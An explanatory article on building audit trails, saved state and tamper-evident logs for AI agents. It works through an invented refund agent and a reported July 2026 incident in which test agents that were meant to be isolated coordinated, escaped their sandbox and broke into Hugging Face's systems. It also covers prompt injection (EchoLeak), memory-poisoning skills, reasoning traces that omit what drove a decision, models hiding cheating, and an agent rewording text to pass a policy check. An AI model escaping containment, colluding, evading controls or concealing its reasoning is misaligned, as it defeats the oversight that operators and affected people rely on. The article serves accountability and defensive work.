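# Audit trails, persistent artifacts and saved state of AI agents: keeping an agent accountable after it is retired

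## What an AI agent leaves behind when it stops

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model pursues a task over many steps by using tools. At each step it might query a database, send an email, edit a file or move money, then look at the result and choose what to do next. Businesses and laboratories now leave such agents to work with little supervision. Sometimes an agent does something it should not have done, and the company that ran it, a customer, an auditor or a court has to work out what happened. By then the agent has often stopped. Investigators can phone an employee who has left the firm, but with a stopped agent they have only the data that someone saved or that nobody deleted.

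*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more directly it acts in the world toward long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction on how to reach them. By this definition, a language model alone does not count as an agent. It becomes one inside a harness, the surrounding software that assembles the model's input, carries out its requests and stores its memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing from January 2026, likewise says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. Saving the model without the harness therefore does not preserve the agent.

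The model accesses the database only through the harness, which carries out the model's written request and returns the result. This exchange is a tool call. A run is one execution of the agent, from receiving a task to stopping. The transcript is the full sequence of inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning trace from one run. The reasoning trace is the text the model writes while working out what to do. An audit trail is a set of records that people keep so that someone else can later establish what an agent did, on what input and under whose authority. A transcript can form part of an audit trail, but it may not record who gave the agent its permissions, and often nothing prevents a person from editing it.

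### An invented refund agent

A hypothetical online shop uses an AI agent to run its refund desk. The agent handles 1,000 customer requests a day, each in its own run, with 20 tool calls per request. It may refund up to 200 euros on its own. The harness keeps a memory file between runs, and the agent can add notes to it.

- Day 40: the agent saves a memory entry that waives photo evidence for repeat customers.
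- Day 120: it pays a disputed 180 euros because of that entry.
- Day 200: the shop retires the agent, after some four million tool calls.
- Day 320: a complaint about the payment arrives.

This case involved no hacking. The payment stayed under the limit, so no human had to review it. When the complaint comes in, the payment is 200 days old, the memory entry that led to it is 280 days old, and the agent has been retired for 120 days.

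*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "misevolution" for cases in which an agent improves itself through use but develops harmful behavior that nobody intended. In the paper's example, a customer-service agent's memory links refunds with top satisfaction ratings, and the agent then issues a refund to a customer who had only asked about the return policy.

### The record, the artifacts and the learned state

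To explain the 180 euros, the shop needs to know what the agent did, what it changed, and why it was inclined to act that way. Each answer depends on a different part of what the agent left behind.

The record of what the agent did includes the transcript from day 120, which should contain the customer's message, the order lookup, the memory entry as the harness loaded it, and the payment call. The shop holds only part of the record, because the payment provider has its own log of the call. Chan and colleagues note that the deployer, the party that operates the agent, generally has access to all the agent's outputs, while a tool provider sees only what reaches its own service. They expect the deployer's logs to be better for understanding how a tool affected the agent, and the provider's logs for understanding how the tool affected the world.

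The agent's changes can be seen in its artifacts, the things it created or altered outside its own run that remain afterwards, such as a file, an account, a credential or a code change. In the shop, these are the transfer in the bank's ledger and the order now marked as refunded. The transcript is not enough because an agent can be wrong about its own results. Anthropic's guide separates the transcript from the outcome with the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run by announcing a booking. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Anthropic makes this distinction to grade tests, but it applies equally to an inquiry. Artifacts are not enough on their own either, since a ledger entry for 180 euros does not include the reason for the payment.

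Finally, to establish the agent's disposition, an investigator needs its learned state, which is everything the agent acquired through training or use that shapes its behaviour. This includes the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), adapters (small add-on sets of weights that fit a model to a job), memory entries and saved skills (procedures the agent has stored for reuse). In the refund case, the decisive piece is one line in a memory file. The transcript from day 120 may show that the harness loaded this line, but it will not show how many other refunds the line affected or where it came from. The line's origin is recorded in one of the thousand transcripts from day 40.

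A transcript also can't show whether the agent would have paid without the entry, because it records only what happened. To test that, somebody has to run the agent again on the same request with the entry removed. Researchers call this a replay, and it requires a snapshot, which is a dated and complete copy of the agent's learned state and the configuration around it.

The categories overlap. In an engineering post on long-running coding agents, Anthropic describes an experiment in which one agent broke a product specification into a task list and a coding agent then built the features one at a time, passing files from each session to the next. Those files are artifacts of one session, but they also affect what the next one does, so anyone who wants to explain the later session has to keep them as learned state.

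### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which agents must exploit specified software vulnerabilities. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another set up a shared message board, reached the public internet, and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the start of these events to 8 July and the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.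 They report that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of those took part in the attack. They estimate that some 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

The agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as central coordinators had all ended their runs by the morning of 12 July, a week before the alert.

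### Three endings and what goes missing

"The agent has stopped" can mean that a run finished, an operator withdrew a deployment, or a developer withdrew the underlying model. Each of these events destroys different things.

The refund desk's agent finishes a thousand runs a day. When a run ends, anything the harness didn't record is lost, along with anything in the run's container (the temporary computer environment in which it worked) that nobody copied out. The transcripts from the OpenAI incident had approximate start and end times but no times for single actions, which Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct. Most of the transcripts also lacked a small amount of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset, and an unknown fraction seem to break off early. The investigators still believe they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. That is a good result,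 and it came from a laboratory that was storing transcripts of its own tests. Commercial customers sometimes ask providers not to store transcripts. Chan and colleagues reported in 2024 that some cloud providers offered language models with no logging, and that Google's version of this kept logs for 72 hours. If the refund agent had run under that 72-hour limit and the shop had kept no copy of its own, the transcript from day 120 would have been deleted around day 123.

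On day 200, the shop withdraws the deployment. The model keeps serving other customers, but the combination of instructions, tool list, permissions and memory file that made up this agent disappears. These are stored in accounts that somebody closes to save money or to tidy up, and nobody at the shop has any reason on day 200 to suspect that one line of the memory file will matter on day 320.

Artifacts, by contrast, remain after the agent stops, because they sit in other systems that closing its account doesn't affect. OpenAI's responders had to terminate six pods (groups of containers on a computing cluster) and remove 22 administrator accounts, all created by the agents, and disable 311 software repositories that had carried the message board. Before this cleanup, on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had found signing-key material and code that the earlier agents had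 left in a readable cache, and had used them to regain administrator access. The default when an agent stops this way is therefore close to the worst possible, because hazardous artifacts remain after the explanation for them is lost.

When a developer withdraws a model, every deployment built on it ends, and so does the chance to ask it anything new. The shop rents the model, so it does not control the withdrawal date, and even if it kept every transcript and the whole memory file, it would have nothing to run them on. Keeping the weights does not solve the problem by itself. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July and isolated its checkpoints, the saved copies of its weights, in restricted storage. This was understandable, because the model had just driven a break-in, but it meant that Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model they were investigating. OpenAI told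 them that its own researchers could not query it either.

Chan and colleagues point out that after an agent stops, a user can start another for the same purpose, potentially with the same inputs and memory, and that investigators may then have to join the two agents' logs. If the shop's next refund agent inherits the old memory file, it will presumably keep waiving photos, and anyone looking for the reason will have to trace it back to an agent that the shop thinks it has retired.

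### From flight recorders to auditable agents

Aviation faced a version of this problem in the 1950s. Seven Comets, the first jet airliners, crashed between 1952 and 1954, killing 110 people. Several broke up at high altitude without survivors or witnesses. According to the National Museum of Australia, David Warren, a fuel chemist at a government laboratory in Melbourne, attended an inconclusive meeting about the crashes and concluded that the experts had too little data. In 1954 he proposed a crashproof recorder for cockpit voices and instrument readings. (Defence Science and Technology Group's *Black box flight recorder*, an official history, dates the invention to 1953.) His prototype held four hours of sound, took eight instrument readings four times a second, and erased the recording unless there was a crash. Australian authorities showed little interest, but in 1967 Australia became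 the first country to require both voice and data recorders in major aircraft.

The Comet inquiry eventually found that the cause was metal fatigue in the airframe, due in part to the square windows, and not any decision by the crew. A flight recorder is useful, but it preserves only one kind of evidence. An agent's learned state corresponds to the airframe, with the added difficulty that it can change in service, as the refund agent's did on day 40.

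In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) argued that robots and autonomous systems should have a recorder that continuously logs sensor data and relevant internal status, because investigators would otherwise struggle to discover why and how a robot caused an accident. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) developed this proposal into a draft open standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, which describes a device or software module that securely records what a robot senses, does and decides.

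For software agents, Chan and colleagues examined identifiers that mark an agent's outputs, real-time monitoring, and activity logs, which they say may also record changes to the agent itself, such as updates to its weights. Because some harms surface late, they concluded that logs may have to persist for a significant time after the agent's lifetime. They suggested studying this option rather than requiring it, since detailed logs of an agent often record its user in detail too. Agents should be easier to record than people because, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes, developers can design them to produce detailed records of their own activity automatically. But the article also finds that visibility into agents remains limited.

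*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people tend to use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is the property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. The auditor also has to establish the context of the behaviour and whether the evidence deserves trust. The shop can pay for as much auditing as it likes on day 320, but whether that leads to accountability depends on how auditable the agent was on days 40 and 120.

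The paper's main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is partly true by definition, because the paper counts accountability as achievable only when the auditor can reach a verdict from the record alone. Real inquiries also draw on artifacts outside that record. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in partly because stolen credentials, found among files the agents had stored in an outside account, matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. The framework also concentrates on actions such as tool calls, approvals and delegations, and expressly leaves out much of the model's internal state, so an agent could satisfy it while its disposition remained an open question.

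Nian and colleagues place a third verdict, "undecidable", between "complied" and "violated", for cases in which the record lacks a field that the rule depends on. Suppose the shop's rule was that only a manager may waive photo evidence. If the harness never recorded who approved the entry on day 40, nobody can tell from four million logged tool calls whether the agent broke the rule, and nobody can add the missing field on day 320.

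## What to record while the agent runs

The refund shop cannot say who approved the day-40 memory entry because nobody expected the question. Programmers usually set up logging to find bugs, so they record error messages and timings but not the name of the manager who set a refund limit. To keep a record that is useful later, the shop has to work out what a reviewer will ask and then choose the fields that would answer those questions.

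Nian and colleagues divide an audit into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. To establish what happened, a reviewer needs the tool call with its parameters, the result, the time, and the effect on the outside system. The context consists of the task, the exact input the model received, the memory entries in that input, and the version of the model and its configuration. To judge compliance, the reviewer needs the permission in force and any human approval. To determine who was responsible, the reviewer needs the names of the requester, the agent and the person who owns the agent. No single field can make the evidence trustworthy, because that depends on protecting the whole record against alteration.

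### The day-120 payment as one record

Here is the disputed payment with all of those fields filled in. The details are as invented as the shop.

| Field | Value for the day-120 payment | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task and requester | Refund for order 7731, from the customer's logged-in account | Who wanted this, and what exactly did they want? |
| Agent and owner | Refund agent, run 119,412; owner: head of customer service | Which agent paid, and who answers for it? |
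| Model and configuration | Version of the rented model, harness version, instruction text no. 6 | Has anything changed since that could explain a different decision today? |
| Exact input | Full text the harness sent to the model, in a linked file | Did something in the text steer the model? |
| Memory entries read | Entry 17, saved on day 40: no photo needed from repeat customers | Which other refunds did the same entry affect? |
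| Tool call | Pay refund: order 7731, 180 euros, to the original card | What did the agent order the payment system to do? |
| Result | Accepted by the payment provider, with a reference number | What did the agent have in front of it when it chose its next step? |
| Time | Call at 14:02:31, result at 14:02:33 | What came before what? |
| Permission in force | Refunds up to 200 euros, granted on day 1 by the head of customer service | Was the agent allowed to do this on that day? |
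| Human approval | None needed below the limit | Did anybody check? |
| Outside effect | 180 euros in the bank ledger; order marked as refunded | Did the money actually move? |

Several rows stay the same throughout a run. The harness can write those once and have the run's 20 tool calls point to them, so the record is smaller than it looks.

If a log omits the parameters of a tool call, it can show that the agent made a payment but not the amount or the recipient. Nian and colleagues use two measures to detect such gaps. Action coverage is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that are present for those actions. Suppose a log includes all 20 tool calls of a run but records only the tool's name, which is one of five fields a reviewer needs for each call. Coverage is then 20/20, or 100%, but fidelity is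 1/5, or 20%, so a dashboard that shows only coverage would not reveal the missing fields.

Without the exact input, the shop could still find the customer's message in its help-desk system, but not the instructions, order history or web page text that the harness had added. The added text matters because attackers can hide instructions in it, a technique called prompt injection. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The public information doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden command for a request from its user, or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. These failures need different fixes, and to tell them apart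 an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, and the model's outputs and reasoning.

The memory row is useful even though the exact input already contains the text of entry 17, because free text is hard to search reliably across four million tool calls. With an entry number in every record, the shop can list in a few seconds every refund for which the model read that entry. Some of those refunds may not have depended on it, because the model can read an entry and ignore it. Nian and colleagues note that ordinary traces show what each step did but not what it relied on, so the reviewer has to infer the dependencies.

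Memory writes need a record too. When entry 17 appeared on day 40, the harness should have logged which run wrote it, what input prompted it, and whether a person agreed. This is not a far-fetched concern. In a scan of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, the same researchers found a skill that told the agent to edit MEMORY.md, a file that shapes the agent's later behaviour. They point out that an attacker could use such an edit to influence future sessions without anyone noticing. (Keeping old versions of the memory is a separate job from logging the changes.)

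Permissions change, so the record has to contain the permissions that applied at the time of each action. If the shop lowers the limit to 100 euros on day 150, a reviewer who opens the settings on day 320 will wrongly conclude that a 180-euro payment made before the change broke the rules.

A blank approval field is nearly as bad as no field, because it could mean that nobody approved the payment, that no approval was needed, or that the logging failed. Whole phases of a run can be ambiguous in the same way. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the text, and a human approves the second attempt. If the log holds only the final send, a reviewer cannot tell whether the run was clean or the agent got around a control. The researchers acknowledge that their measure of phase coverage cannot by itself distinguish a phase that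 never occurred from one that nobody recorded, and they suggest explicit markers for when a phase begins and ends. A simple version for the shop is to write "none needed" instead of leaving a field blank, and to log blocked and failed attempts as carefully as successful ones.

Finally, the result and the outside effect are worth recording separately because they sometimes differ. If the payment provider accepts the call but its reply gets lost, the harness logs a timeout and the agent may pay again. The transcript would then show one failure and one success, while the bank ledger would show two payments totalling 360 euros.

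### Where to capture it

No single part of the system can supply all eleven rows. The shop could collect them from four places that it or its suppliers control: the harness, a gateway in front of the tools, the operating system and network, and the model provider.

The harness is the obvious place to start recording because it assembles the input, which makes it the best source for what the model received, including which memory entries. Ezell and colleagues want separate logs for every component of the harness, not just for the model, because a programming agent might fail to fix a bug when the harness doesn't pass on all the error messages. A log of the model alone would make that failure look like the model's mistake. The harness is less reliable for recording what happens after a call leaves it. If a coding agent launches a script that makes 500 network requests, the harness may log only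 a single command. An agent with broad access to the machine may also be able to reach the log.

A tool gateway checks every tool call before it runs. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a gateway that members of their own group built. Aegis inspects the arguments of each call, applies the operator's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human. It records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the delay is too small to justify running an agent without a gateway. For the refund agent's 20 calls, it would add about a sixth of a second per customer.

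False alarms are a better objection. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a curated test set, but it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate the refund desk, with 20,000 calls a day, would get 240 false alarms daily. The shop could avoid them by using the gateway only to record calls, but then it would no longer block attacks. In either mode, the gateway log omits the agent's reasons for the call and any action that bypassed the gateway.

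The operating system and the network can cover that other route, because they can log which programs ran, which files changed and which addresses the machine contacted, whether or not the agent used its official tools. But these logs contain very little about what the actions meant. For the day-120 payment, a network log would typically record an encrypted connection to the payment provider, with no amount and no customer. I doubt this kind of logging is worth much effort for a refund agent with a short list of fixed tools. For agents that can run arbitrary commands, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face, this logging is the only one of the four that can record what a script does once it is running.

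The model provider has the model's input and output text and the model version. It may also have the full reasoning trace when customers get only a summary. But it has no independent evidence of whether a tool ran, and it may not keep the text for long. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's default in May 2025 was to keep business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years after a detected policy violation. Under the 30-day default, the provider would delete its copy of the refund run around day 150.

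It makes sense for the shop to record context in the harness and actions at the gateway, and to check both against the payment provider's own log. The check is useful because the provider records the request it received rather than the one the agent reported making.

### When one agent hands work to another

If the refund agent passes the job to a second agent that handles payments for the whole shop, rather than paying customers itself, the gateway's record of the 180 euros names the payments agent. Nian and colleagues found this gap in Aegis too, which recorded the immediate executor and the session but not the full chain of delegation behind them. They list the problem as unsolved and ask how a gateway could record the chain without forcing every agent framework to adopt the same format.

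Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose an answer. Their text is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. It dates from May 2026, expires on 19 November 2026 unless someone updates or replaces it, and has no official standing beyond work in progress. The idea is that every participant writes its own records and passes a shared identifier along with each request. The draft has four types of record, which in the shop would look like this:

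- An interaction record holds the customer's request and the refund agent's replies, plus any approval or refusal by a person.
- A delegation record states that the refund agent authorised the payments agent to pay up to 180 euros on order 7731 within the next 30 minutes.
- An action record holds the call to the payment provider, with the chain behind it: customer, refund agent, payments agent.
- An authorization transition record notes a change in what someone may do, such as a manager raising the limit, a permission expiring, or a one-off approval.

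Each record has its own number, a trace number shared by the whole job, and the number of its parent, the event that led to it. A reviewer who starts from the payment can follow the parent numbers back to the customer's message, even if three companies hold the records. Participants may add themselves to the delegation chain but may not remove or reorder the names already in it. If the sequence of authorization records is complete, a reviewer can use it to find which permission was in force at any moment of the run.

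The sample records in the draft are placeholders and were not written as one consistent story, but they show how one missing field can prevent an auditor from reaching a conclusion. In one record, an agent with permission to write to the calendar creates an event at 10:00. In another, with the same trace number, a user approves a change from read-only to read-and-write permission at 10:02. Taken literally, the agent acted two minutes before it had approval. An auditor could not confirm this, because the second record names the user who approved the change but not the agent whose permission changed.

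Kuehlewind and Birkholz say their design can't help when an outside service refuses to record what happened on its side or when all the parties collude, and that it doesn't address the model's alignment. I would add that it depends on adoption. The draft removes the need for a central observer only if everybody passes on the identifiers and uses a common structure, which is close to the condition that Nian and colleagues hoped to avoid.

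A trace number that links records across companies also reduces privacy, because it lets those companies link a customer's activities. The chain also reveals who took part in a job and roughly how large it was. The draft's remedies include replacing the chain with an opaque code before it leaves the company, which keeps the key, and storing a digital fingerprint of sensitive content instead of the content itself.

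Within one organisation, it is easier to decide who is responsible for the audit trail. Whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that starts the agents and routes work between them, has to keep the trail coherent, because nobody else can tell when a link is missing.

### What each party should keep

Event records show what an agent did in one case. To find out why, investigators often have to examine the system around it. Ezell and colleagues group the possible causes into system factors such as training and instructions, contextual factors such as a misleading web page or a broken tool, and cognitive errors such as overlooking or misreading information. They then ask what evidence would help tell these causes apart. Some of it should go straight into an incident report. The rest is too sensitive or bulky to include, so developers and deployers should keep it for investigators who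 ask.

| Evidence | Include in the incident report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the non-sensitive parts that bear on the incident | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and anonymised user and session numbers |
| System documentation | Links to public documentation, exact model and system version, non-sensitive runtime settings | Documentation of training, evaluations and safeguards; a change log for each new version |
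| Tools | Name and version, what the tool lets the agent do, access requirements, user data it collects | Calls and responses, instructions the agent received, how it got access, errors, the tool's state before, during and after use |

The runtime settings include the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Investigators need these settings to rerun the incident. For severe incidents, the researchers want developers to also give investigators secure access to the harness code and the model.

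A change log helps investigators work out why an agent's behavior changed. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model started flattering its users. A few days later, OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might together have caused the flattery. Without a list of the changes, an outsider would have even less to go on.

This list comes from a framework of possible causes, not from experience of many investigations, and the paper's one detailed case, EchoLeak, relies on public information. So the list is probably better at showing what might matter than at ranking it, and a small firm would struggle to keep everything on it. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer where agents make purchases, help with financial decisions or handle weapon-related content. The refund agent moves money, so its logs should be a high priority.

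The duties follow from who controls what:

- The developer of the agent has to build the logging, and it should cover rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information as well as completed actions. Users also need a readable view of what the agent did on their behalf.
- The deployer fits the logging to the job, protects the logs, and connects them to alerts so that somebody looks at them before a complaint arrives.
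- The model's developer supplies verifiable information about the model's origin and tells customers when it changes in a way that matters.

The shop is a deployer and possibly also the developer of its agent, but it rents the model, so it can't produce a change log for training it didn't do. If it wants one on day 320, it should write that requirement into its contract with the model's provider before day 1.

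### Reasoning traces as evidence

The event record above has no row for the reasoning trace. The trace is worth keeping, but it is a different kind of evidence from the rest.

A trace is attractive because it can contain the options the model considered, the rule it applied, and sometimes a plain statement of intent. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI evaluation in which the agent's trace included its plan to cheat by skipping software tests. If the trace from day 120 includes the rule that a repeat customer needs no photo, the shop has a good lead within a minute.

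But a model's stated reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models, whose weights outsiders can download, 498 multiple-choice questions with hints inserted into the prompts. The hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs, and Young measured how often the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the type of hint, at 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with the user. Earlier tests that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

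The entry in the refund agent's memory works much like one of these hints, as text in the input that pushes the model toward a decision. If the shop's model resembled the ones in the test, its trace could fail to mention the entry between 10% and 60% of the time. I wouldn't rely on those figures, because the tested models were answering multiple-choice questions rather than deciding refunds, and none of them was carrying out tool calls. The measurement is also uncertain. In related work by Young, three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Still, a trace that doesn't mention a factor is weak evidence that the factor played no part. This is why there is a separate memory row, which the harness fills in from what it loaded, whatever the model writes about it.

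One result is still a strong reason to keep traces. Using a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers. A company that saves only the agent's replies therefore loses most of the acknowledgements.

Some reasoning traces are more trustworthy than others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) surveys evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites work on "performative" reasoning, in which the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. The trace of a complicated break-in should therefore be more informative than the trace of a routine refund, which the model could probably have decided without writing out its reasoning. This limits how useful traces are in practice, because most businesses use agents for routine decisions.

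Training is part of the explanation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that developers reward reasoning that ends in the right answer, without requiring the written steps to be a valid derivation of it. Training on the trace itself can make it less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide the misbehaviour. The model's documentation should therefore record whether the developer penalised its reasoning in this way, because an investigator will need to know.

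*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that researchers who use traces as evidence test whether the traces represent the model's decision process, and report the result. The same standard makes sense for an inquiry. On day 320, the shop could treat the trace as a lead and check it against the memory row. If the shop still has a working copy of the agent, it could then replay the request without entry 17.

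Traces also contain a lot of personal data. The refund agent's reasoning may repeat the customer's complaint and address, and include guesses about whether the customer is lying, which could be embarrassing if read out in court. The practical solution is to store traces separately from the event records, let fewer people open them, and put only a link in the main record. The shop can then show an auditor the payment without showing everything the model wrote about the customer.

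### A survey of six open-source projects

For an indirect indication of how many agent systems keep this kind of record, Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six prominent open-source projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) for security flaws. They reasoned that a system that fails basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. The scan produced 617 findings, of which 269 were rated critical and 134 were in the highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tool functions that accept input from the model without validating it.

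The same group built the scanner, which Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) describe in *Agent Audit*. It reads code and configuration files without running them. It checks whether untrusted text can reach a dangerous operation, such as a function that executes code, and looks for exposed passwords and excessive permissions. On the group's own benchmark of 42 known flaws, it found 40 and raised 6 false alarms, while two general-purpose scanners found 10 and 11.

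Findings from real software are harder to interpret than benchmark results. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version on OpenClaw, it returned 680 findings, and automatic sorting marked 615 of them as likely false alarms. Most of those reflected OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its plugins. The six projects may well have a different rate of false alarms, but the OpenClaw result is a reason not to count all 617 of their findings as flaws.

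Even if every finding were correct, the security findings would be weak evidence about auditability. The two are related in that an attacker who can run code on the agent's machine may be able to edit the log. But a project could keep excellent records or none at all, however secure its tool functions are, and the scan never checked whether any of the six projects logs approvals or memory entries. Five of the six also come from papers published in 2023 or 2024, and none is a commercial deployment. Nian and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the findings proxy evidence and say that they have not yet fully audited any deployed system.

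A direct survey would give each agent a task that ends in a known violation, give its log to someone who wasn't there, and count how many of the reviewer's questions that person can answer. In the meantime, the researchers propose an Auditability Card, on which an agent system's makers disclose which actions and phases it records, which rules a reviewer can check, how far back responsibility can be traced, what protects the record, and what happens if the logs go missing. They filled one in for Aegis as an illustration and reported no built-in recovery for missing logs.

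## Making the record tamper-evident

By day 320, the refund shop has a motive to edit its own log. A customer is disputing a payment, the head of customer service granted the permission that allowed it, and several employees can change the database that records both. Any outsider who reads the entry for day 120 will want to know whether it has been changed since.

A record is tamper-evident if a reviewer can detect later changes to it, even if nothing prevented them. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 32 bytes, whether the input is one word or every transcript the refund agent ever produced. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Anyone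 who kept the 32 bytes can therefore check whether a file has changed.

### Chaining three events together

The harness can protect a whole log by including each entry's hash in the next entry. Here are three events from the day-120 run, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Event | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read memory entry 17 | 0000 | 8c1e |
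| 2 | Pay refund: order 7731, 180 euros | 8c1e | 52fa |
| 3 | Mark order 7731 as refunded | 52fa | e907 |

The hash in the last column covers everything else in its row, including the previous hash. Event 1 has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value.

Suppose an employee changes 180 euros to 80 in event 2. A reviewer recomputes the hash of that row and gets b36d instead of the recorded 52fa. If the employee also replaces 52fa with b36d, event 2 passes this check, but event 3 still has 52fa as its previous hash. Updating that value changes event 3's own hash, so the employee has to rewrite every later entry too.

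The end of the log is a weak spot, because no later entry refers to the last one. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A hash chain alone exposed the changes at nine positions but not at the final event. Someone can also cut off the last 200 entries and leave a valid, shorter chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) confirmed this in a test of a chain with signed entries. The check exposed changes to an entry's time, tool or arguments but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

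The bigger problem is that anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite all of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues needed about 48 microseconds to record an event with a hash chain. At that speed, the shop could rebuild all four million entries in a little over three minutes, and the new chain would pass every check. A hash chain that stays inside the shop therefore protects against a careless employee, but not against the shop rewriting its own log to mislead a customer.

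Digital signatures don't solve this if the shop holds the signing key, because it can also sign the new version. Nian and colleagues rank log integrity on a scale from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained, to signed. The scale has no level for hashes held by an outsider, so a log that its operator can rewrite and re-sign could still get the top rating.

The solution is to give the latest hash to an outside party, which engineers call anchoring. Suppose the shop emails the hash of its last entry to its accountant every midnight. The accountant learns nothing about the customers. But if the shop later changes an entry from before that midnight and rebuilds the chain, the new hash won't match the one in the accountant's inbox. The same comparison reveals missing entries at the end. Entries made since the last email can still be changed without detection, so the shop has to decide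 how many hours of the log to leave unprotected.

### Proving one event out of a million

With a plain hash chain, a reviewer needs every entry between a payment and the midnight hash to check one against the other. On a busy day, that means thousands of entries about other people's refunds.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The harness hashes each event, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash, the root, is left. The shop lodges only the root. If the log has four events, A, B, C and D, the shop can prove that B is in the tree by handing over B, the hash of A, and the joint hash of C and D. The reviewer hashes B, combines the result with the hash of A and hashes again, then combines that with the joint hash of C and D and hashes once more. If the result equals the root, B was in the log when the shop lodged the root.

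Doubling the number of events adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings cover 1,048,576 events, so a proof for one event among a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A proof for one of the refund agent's four million tool calls takes 22 hashes, or 704 bytes.

The reviewer sees the disputed payment in full and only hashes of everything else. But a reviewer can uncover short, predictable text by hashing likely guesses until one matches. Adding a secret random value to each event before hashing it prevents this.

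### Forward integrity, timestamps and write-once storage

If the shop anchors its log at midnight, an intruder who takes over the logging machine at 15:00 can rewrite the whole day's entries, including the payment at 14:02. Forward integrity mostly prevents this. The idea goes back to a 1997 report by Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, who later set out the cryptography behind it in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001).

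The logging machine holds a secret key and uses it to compute a code for each entry, which nobody can compute without the key. At regular intervals, for example every minute, the machine runs the key through a one-way function, keeps the result as its new key and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in at 15:00 finds the 15:00 key but cannot compute the 14:02 key from it, so if he changes the 14:02 entry, its code will be wrong. An auditor who holds the first key can derive all the later ones and check every entry.

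*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that needs little computation and also stops the intruder from reading the earlier entries. This would be useful for a log that contains customers' complaints.

Forward integrity doesn't protect entries written after the break-in, because the intruder then has the current key. It also doesn't stop the shop from forging entries if the shop keeps a copy of the first key. So an outside auditor has to hold that key, and the customer has to trust the auditor not to forge entries with it.

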